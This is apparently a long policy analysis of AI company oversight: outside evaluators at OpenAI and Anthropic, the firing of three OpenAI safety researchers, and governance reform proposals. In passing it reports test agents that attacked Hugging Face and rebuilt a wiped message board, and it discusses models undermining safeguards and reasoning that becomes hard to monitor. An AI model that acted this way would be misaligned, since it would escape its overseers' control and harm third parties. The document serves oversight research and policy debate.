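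A report may appear after the company has replaced the models it covers, even if the visit lasted only six weeks. This matters less for Transluce's work than for a test of a single model, because weaknesses in OpenAI's test methods could carry over to later models. METR's work on OpenAI's largest training run could be more timely if OpenAI receives the results before deciding whether to release the model.

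thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators and the work itself, but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. The assessments are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Some of these limits may loosen, since OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions.

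OpenAI has a better claim to have met the accord, which requires an outside assessment of the company's controls but does not require employee-level access. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI would detect a model trying to undermine its safeguards, and OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring.

### Who pays the auditor

Listed companies have paid their own financial auditors for generations, even though paying an examiner gives a company a way to influence the result. The arrangement failed badly at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for the audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work, so an honest but unwelcome opinion could have cost Andersen more than the audit fee.

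American law still lets companies pay their own auditors, but since 2002 it has required a listed company's audit committee, rather than its managers, to hire and oversee the auditor. It also bans auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and a public board inspects the auditors' work. An auditor that cannot see enough of the accounts can refuse to give an opinion, which causes serious trouble for the company because it must file audited accounts.

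AI evaluators have few of these protections. OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own evaluators, although Anthropic's trustees reportedly must approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic resembles the ties that contributed to the problem at Enron, but the ban on other services does not apply to AI evaluations. An evaluator that lacks access can say so publicly, much as an auditor can refuse to give an opinion, but the company can still release its model without a favourable report.

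Evaluators who take no fee avoid part of the problem. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. But METR and Transluce still need each company's permission to return. The terms of Transluce's larger assessment at OpenAI are not final, so Transluce will be negotiating for more access at about the time it publishes its first report.

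Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. METR resembles them more in its daily access than in its legal position. Bank examiners work for the regulator, and a bank can neither choose them nor end the inspection.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around 1 October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases, the company's arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable.

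Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Staff and monitoring software can check it for signs that an agent plans to cheat or break out. A new design that hid more of this reasoning might make a model better at its work but harder to supervise.

On 1 October OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. A week later the researchers published their letter to the SSC, the company's Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave these accounts of their conduct:

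- Korbak had tried to follow the policies in force while he worked with METR. The investigation had no precedent, and "internal policies were being developed in real time".
- Balesni had coordinated his work with directors and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, with permission. She asked the IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

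All three denied leaking information to a news site about new designs that would be harder to monitor. They had heard rumours about a memo to the board, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI told him in a meeting that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months about the loss of monitoring. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports.

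The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed evaluators, to avoid developments that would make frontier models harder to monitor, and to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or limit auditors' access.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns, that OpenAI forgave good-faith mistakes, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. They agreed with the researchers that the whole industry, including OpenAI, must commit to keeping models monitorable. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers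 after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces their statement.

### Two accounts that outsiders cannot check

OpenAI gave no further details of what the three had done, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The public has not seen the company's investigation, the policies that applied or the messages in question. The researchers' accounts are more specific, but the researchers are defending their reputations and may have left out facts that hurt their case. They did not name the directors and executives Balesni says he coordinated with.

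Both sides could be partly right. Suppose a researcher had sent METR excerpts from agents' logs all summer, and in September the company began to require a lawyer's approval for each one. If he then sent another without approval, the company could treat as a policy violation what he considered normal work. Dismissal would still be harsh for a single such mistake, but OpenAI says the breach went further than the letter describes.

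The SSC could ask OpenAI for the evidence without waiting for a court to order the company to produce it. It is unclear whether managers consulted the committee before dismissing the researchers, or whether it examined the case after receiving their letter. It had good reason to examine the case, because managers whose work it oversees had dismissed people who could have told it about a safety problem. Employees outside California's whistleblower protections would have particular reason to watch how the committee responded.

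Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that the case drew lawmakers' attention. Wang wrote that OpenAI's leaders were saying they strongly agreed with the letter. Under the November contracts, OpenAI kept working with METR and brought in three other groups, so the researchers' worst fear did not come true. Their fear of narrower access was more accurate. All three researchers said afterwards that the terms fell short of Altman's promise and would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni added that "nobody had a good answer" when he asked colleagues, before he left, why they were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more.

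### Open conversation and company secrets

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information from outside evaluators. A competitor that learned how to train a better model could save months of work, and an attacker might exploit a weakness that hasn't been fixed. Evaluators can also be attacked. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. In the other, attackers probed METR's systems, although METR believed they had not reached sensitive information.

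But the information a company most wants to keep secret can be what an evaluator most needs. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR, and architecture is what the dismissed researchers feared would make AI reasoning unreadable. METR could still test whether a finished model's written reasoning matches its behaviour. But without knowing the architecture, it might not learn why the reasoning had become less reliable, or that the company was about to make the problem worse.

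Redactions address this conflict only after an evaluator has the information, when the company decides what the public may see. Restrictions on contact with staff take effect earlier and can do more damage, because an evaluator who never hears about a problem cannot ask for the records. METR therefore proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with employees. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI chooses whom the evaluators may meet, and an employee who has read about the dismissals may be cautious even in an approved conversation. Anthropic encourages employees to speak freely, which gives METR a better chance of hearing something unexpected.

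Whistleblower law may not protect staff who speak to outside evaluators. California's AI law protects certain safety staff, but does not list outside evaluators among the permitted recipients of their reports. An engineer who answers an evaluator's question may therefore depend on the company's own rules. Researchers dismissed by OpenAI say its rules were still changing while they worked under them. Written rules on what staff may share would protect evaluators' sources and make it easier for a company to prove a real breach.

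Members of the SSC could meet safety staff regularly without managers present, rather than wait for an evaluator's report. Less would need to be redacted for them, because they already owe the organisation a duty of confidentiality. Korbak says he raised his concerns about monitoring for months, but he has not said whether they reached the committee before his letter did.

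## Proposals for reorganising how AI companies are governed

Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can ask questions and publish findings, but they have no power to stop anything. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed giving an outsider that power. They also want companies to publish who makes each important decision and how long it takes to build and check a model. Other authors propose changing the boards and trusts that AI companies already have, or giving the government more control.

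### A named owner for each decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose making a named senior person accountable for each consequential decision. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. The public would see a summary with the accountable person's name and whether anyone had objected. Only an outside supervisor would see the objectors' names, so that junior employees could object without risking their careers.

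The record would also cover smaller decisions. On 27 June 2026, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the cybersecurity test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Under this proposal, one person would have had to sign that advice and answer any objection in writing. Each AI agent would have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, after which it would stop unless someone renewed it.

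Keeping these records takes staff time, and someone must decide which of a company's daily choices are consequential. Owners might also become too cautious, like surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. The authors would therefore judge an owner on whether a decision was reasonable given the evidence at the time, not on its outcome. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if companies adopted the idea.

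### A supervisor who can stop work

Rosenbacke and colleagues compare embedded evaluators unfavourably with bank supervisors, who do not depend on the bank for their pay and can escalate from a question to a warning to an order. They propose a supervisory team inside each AI company, with the same access as an employee and money from a fund that all participating developers pay into. The team could halt actions on a short published list: training above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The person with this power would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them.

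A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. If the manager and the board each had two days, a supervisor's objection on 27 June would have reached the independent body on 1 July, ten days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

That body does not exist yet, and the paper describes it inconsistently. In the outline, its five to seven members judge companies' published answers about who holds control, but do not inspect models and cannot stop anything. Elsewhere, it is the last step for an unresolved concern, and only it can extend an emergency stop. To do that within days, it would need technical staff and access that the outline leaves out. The outline also limits each contributor to 20% of the body's funding, so the body would need at least five contributors. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were the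 only ones and one withdrew, the other four could not replace its share without exceeding the limit. The authors hope that large investment funds will pay too.

The main weakness is that the supervisor's power would rest on a contract. A company facing a stop on years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. The paper acknowledges this and predicts that legislation will eventually be necessary. It would also delay the stops on training and release until a set number of developers had signed, so that no company had to slow down alone.

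A supervisor may also hesitate to use a power it has. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### Time to build and time to check

Each company would publish two figures, time to build and time to check, to show whether checking is falling behind development. Time to build runs from the start of training until a model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose scope was set in advance. Each company would also publish a rule on what must be finished before the next important step. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for unresolved findings that a company carries from one model into the next.

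No company publishes these figures, but OpenAI's public dates allow a rough comparison. After GPT-5.2 in December 2025, its three main releases came at intervals of 56, 28 and 49 days, an average of about 44. In the Hugging Face case, the length of the checking period depends on when the count starts and ends.

| What counts as checking | Length | Compared with the 44-day release interval |
|---|---|---|
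| From the alert of 27 June until OpenAI understood its role on 20 July | 23 days | About half |
| From the first sighting in late May until 20 July | At least 50 days | Slightly longer |
| From the first sighting until the technical report of 26 August | At least 87 days | About twice as long |

By the middle measure, a warning about agents' behaviour went unexplained for longer than the typical interval between OpenAI's main model releases. The outside assessments that OpenAI announced in November cover a similar range, from Transluce's six-week visit, which lasts about one release interval, to Apollo's four-month project, which lasts nearly three.

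These figures cannot show whether OpenAI builds models faster than anyone can check them. The interval between releases measures how often models come out, not how long each takes to build, and a company can develop several at once. If one model took six months to build, the 50-day delay would be little more than a quarter of that time. Nobody was investigating for most of the delay, so it does not measure how long a review takes. Several of the agents were research models that OpenAI never planned to release, so the two figures describe different models. A single incident that went badly is also weak evidence of normal practice.

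Even accurate figures would not show that a model was safe. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a review can be "long and inadequate, or short and excellent", and that there is no natural limit above which the ratio becomes dangerous. They expect companies to manipulate both numbers, for instance by claiming that building began later than it did, so they want the supervisor to keep the records.

The published rule would probably do more than the figures. If OpenAI had promised not to restart an interrupted test until staff could explain what the agents had done, it would have broken that promise on 7 July, when it restarted its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had wiped the agents' message board before restarting, and the agents built a new one within days of the restart.

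### A safety committee that the law requires

Fan and Nguyen want states to amend their corporate law to require an AI Safety Committee on every AI startup's board. They point to the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 because they believed the company had repeatedly failed to address their concerns. The committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. It would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and set up a structure for holding managers accountable.

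The proposal is based on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. The authors accept that a young company needs its money for building AI models, but think that safety justifies the expense.

According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's safety and risk committee would not meet the proposed standard because it has only two members, neither of whom is an AI researcher. OpenAI's committee would not meet it because only some of its members are AI researchers. Finding three experts for every startup could be difficult, since many of the best-qualified people work for the companies or hope to. *Who controls powerful AI?* suggests that the venture capitalists' trade association could publish a list of candidates, which would give investors' representatives some influence over who oversees their investments.

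The committee's power is also limited, because the proposal lets it make recommendations to the board but not halt a release. A rule for startups would not cover Google and Meta. A company could also avoid one state's law by incorporating in another.

### Giving committees their own staff and budget

A committee of experts with no staff still depends on managers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that could endanger astronauts' lives. Under the same principle, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would hire and pay its own investigators and be able to protect them from dismissal. They could read test results as they came in, rather than wait for managers to summarise them.

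The cost would be small for a large developer. Paying twenty specialists $1 million each a year would cost Anthropic less than three hours' revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Keeping them independent would be harder, because an investigator who hopes to work for the company later may avoid upsetting its managers. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a waiting period before anyone on the supervisor's team could join the developer. A committee could apply the same rule to its staff, but fewer people would then want the job.

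### Pay for everyone who holds shares

A well-informed committee can still lose to employees who want a release because they own shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* proposes tying those shares to safety goals, which would reduce this pressure before a dispute begins. It suggests that an outside body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) should judge whether the company has met the goals. The chapter also cites research on pay linked to environmental and social goals, which found that executives almost always reach their targets.

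A rising share price could cancel the incentive to avoid serious incidents. Suppose an engineer will receive 12,000 shares if her company avoids them for three years, and 6,000 if it doesn't. At $83 a share, an incident would cost her $498,000. But if the risky release that caused it also doubled the share price, her 6,000 shares would be worth as much as 12,000 at the old price. The penalty would need to be larger than any gain she could expect from taking the risk.

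The chapter's other remedy, paying staff in cash borrowed from socially minded investors, would avoid this problem. Such investors are scarce partly because private companies cannot sell securities to the general public. Anthropic's listing makes that limit easier to overcome.

### A guardian that investors can dismiss

Fried and Reiter's preferred safeguard is to let investors dismiss the mission guardian, which addresses the risk that guardians start a damaging fight. The title of Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026) raises the objection that if investors can remove trustees for costing them money, the trustees may give way on the releases where restraint is most expensive.

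The terms on which shareholders can override Anthropic's trust have been hard to establish. Before the listing, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the company's charter that would let shareholders override the trust against its will, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. If thezvi is right that the founders and employees can now jointly overrule the trust, that power belongs mostly to people whose work the trustees are supposed to check.

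Vacancies can also weaken an oversight body, even if nobody dismisses it. According to loops, one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive could break a tie. If the trust's three directors had wanted to block a release and the other three had disagreed, the decision would have gone to the chief executive, the person they were trying to restrain.

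Delaying the effect of a vote to dismiss a guardian could preserve some of the benefit of giving investors that power. If the vote took effect only after six months, investors could still end a long and pointless fight but couldn't overturn a two-month pause. The guardian would have less reason to fear investors over a single release and more reason to explain a pattern of refusals. Publishing the voting threshold would take almost no effort.

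### Separate boards

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Fried and Reiter doubt that the 2025 restructuring did much to reduce the risk of another breakdown, partly because the Foundation can still override investors. Eldar and Ørberg instead want a more independent nonprofit. Completely separate boards would serve that aim, since the Foundation's directors would no longer have to judge decisions they had made on the company's board.

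The strongest argument against fully separating the two boards comes from OpenAI's history. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that the nonprofit board of 2023 misjudged the reaction to Sam Altman's dismissal partly because it was far removed from the staff and from the company's dependence on Microsoft. Separate boards could repeat that mistake. Non-voting observers reduce the problem, and the Foundation already has two on the company's board. If every director who sits on both boards chose one, the observers could keep the Foundation informed without having to defend the company's decisions. The Foundation would still need its own staff to check what managers told the observers.

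### A public representative on the board

People outside a company who bear the risk of an accident usually have no vote on its board. Christopher Stone, a law professor, proposed public directors for large American companies in his book *Where the Law Ends* (1975). At an AI developer, a government agency could appoint a director who saw the same papers as the other directors and whom shareholders could not remove.

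The main objection to a public director is that one director can achieve little. On Anthropic's board of seven, a public director could lose every vote by six to one. Under ordinary Delaware law, directors owe their duties to the company and must keep its secrets, so an outvoted public director could not simply warn the newspapers. A statute could let that person report certain dangers to a regulator within 24 hours, which would be more useful than a single vote. If the government appointed the director, an administration could also use the seat to reward an ally or obtain information for political purposes.

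### A licence tied to governance standards

Rosenbacke and colleagues begin with voluntary disclosure but expect lasting oversight to require licences, compulsory reporting and penalties. A government could grant a licence only to companies that name the person who can stop training, give their safety committee its own staff, and show that they have tested a shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues also mention regulatory markets, in which governments license private supervisors and require companies to buy oversight from one of them.

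A careful company may lose customers to a careless one, and licensing addresses this by requiring both to meet the same standard. Its main drawback is that large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than small ones, so it may protect the leading developers from competition. The paper suggests lighter rules for less capable developers, but accepts that these would only narrow the gap.

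A company could also satisfy the rules on paper while its managers ignored them, as happened with food regulations at Blue Bell. Withdrawing a licence would be drastic, and a regulator might hesitate to do it if hundreds of millions of people used the company's products, as the Swiss authorities hesitated over Credit Suisse. Requiring a licence before each large training run would be easier to enforce, because the regulator would not have to shut down anything customers already relied on.

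### A regulator able to halt training

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most sweeping outside controls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), their bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

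Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Their support suggests that staff do not always push for faster development.

Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that the dangers deserve attention, but argues that the proposal would give Washington too much power. A cabinet department would decide which systems could proceed, and an administration could use that authority against companies it disliked. The article also questions the government's competence, citing losses at the Postal Service and Amtrak, although it concedes that these do not prove an AI regulator would fail. The objection about political misuse is stronger. A department with a fixed budget, published criteria and decisions subject to court review would be less vulnerable to such misuse, but reviews would take longer.

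The bill's supervision of development could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but only if officials had access to the test records and enough staff to understand them. Approval before deployment would not have prevented it, because the attack happened during testing. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress. In a Senate speech, Sanders called AI a national emergency and urged Congress to act immediately, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*.

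### Public ownership

Sanders has also proposed that the public own half of the leading AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund (Hale, 2026, *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*). Cameron (2026), who opposes the idea in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, says the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, and his administration has taken one in the chipmaker Intel. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend such stakes, arguing that critics overlook their civic benefits.

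A public stake would give citizens a share of the profits, but not necessarily control. If the fund held half of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would have about 25% of the general vote, because the founders' special share carries 50.1%. It would have no say over the directors whom the trust elects. A government that wanted to halt a release would need different voting rights or a separate law.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the plan would give the government both major control over these companies and a reason to make sure they never fail. If the fund held $7 trillion, a safety rule that lowered share prices by 1% would cost the public $70 billion. Ministers who planned to spend the fund's income might resist that rule as strongly as any private investor. The state would become another of what *Amoral Drift* calls superstakeholders,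 and it would also have the power to write the law. Cameron adds that technology companies are a poor fit for a sovereign wealth fund because they differ from the industries that support the funds in Norway and Alaska.

### How quickly each check acts and what pressure it withstands

| Proposal | Could it act within days? | Would it withstand investors, staff and rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision owner | Yes, if the owner chooses to stop | Weakly, because the owner works for the company |
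| Supervisor with a stop | Yes, with short time limits | Well, until the company leaves the contract |
| Published rule on finishing checks | Yes, if the company follows it | Weakly, until rivals adopt it too |
| Safety committee required by law | Only with staff and the power to halt work | Partly, because investors can still influence the board |
| Pay tied to safety | No | It reduces pressure from staff, unless the share price rises sharply |
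| Guardian that investors can dismiss | No faster than now | Poorly, because yielding to investors is part of the design |
| Separate boards | No faster than now, and perhaps slower | Better against investors, but not against staff or rivals |
| Public director | Yes for a warning, no for a stop | Shareholders cannot remove the director, but the board can ignore them |
| Licence | Yes, if work needs approval first | Well, except against lobbying and foreign rivals |
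| Regulator able to halt training | Yes, with access and enough staff | Well against companies, less well against politicians |
| Public ownership | No | Poorly, because the state gains from higher profits |

How well a slow regulator can check a company depends heavily on what happens when nobody acts. If training needs approval, the regulator's delay holds up the company. But if training continues until someone objects, the delay lets it go on, and the regulator could be useless. Requiring approval also has a drawback, because an overworked regulator could hold up harmless models, including ones that repair security flaws.

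Investors have little power over a supervisor whom the company cannot dismiss, but the company may still leave the scheme if a competitor is about to overtake it. Legislation deals with competitive pressure better because domestic rivals must follow the same rule. It would not bind a Chinese developer, so Sanders and Casar also want international agreements and export controls.

Combining proposals could fill some of these gaps. A committee with its own staff could investigate an alert within a day, and a law requiring every domestic developer to pause during such investigations would reduce the commercial disadvantage of pausing. The committee could start work under a company's existing rules, but the law's supporters do not yet have the votes to pass it.
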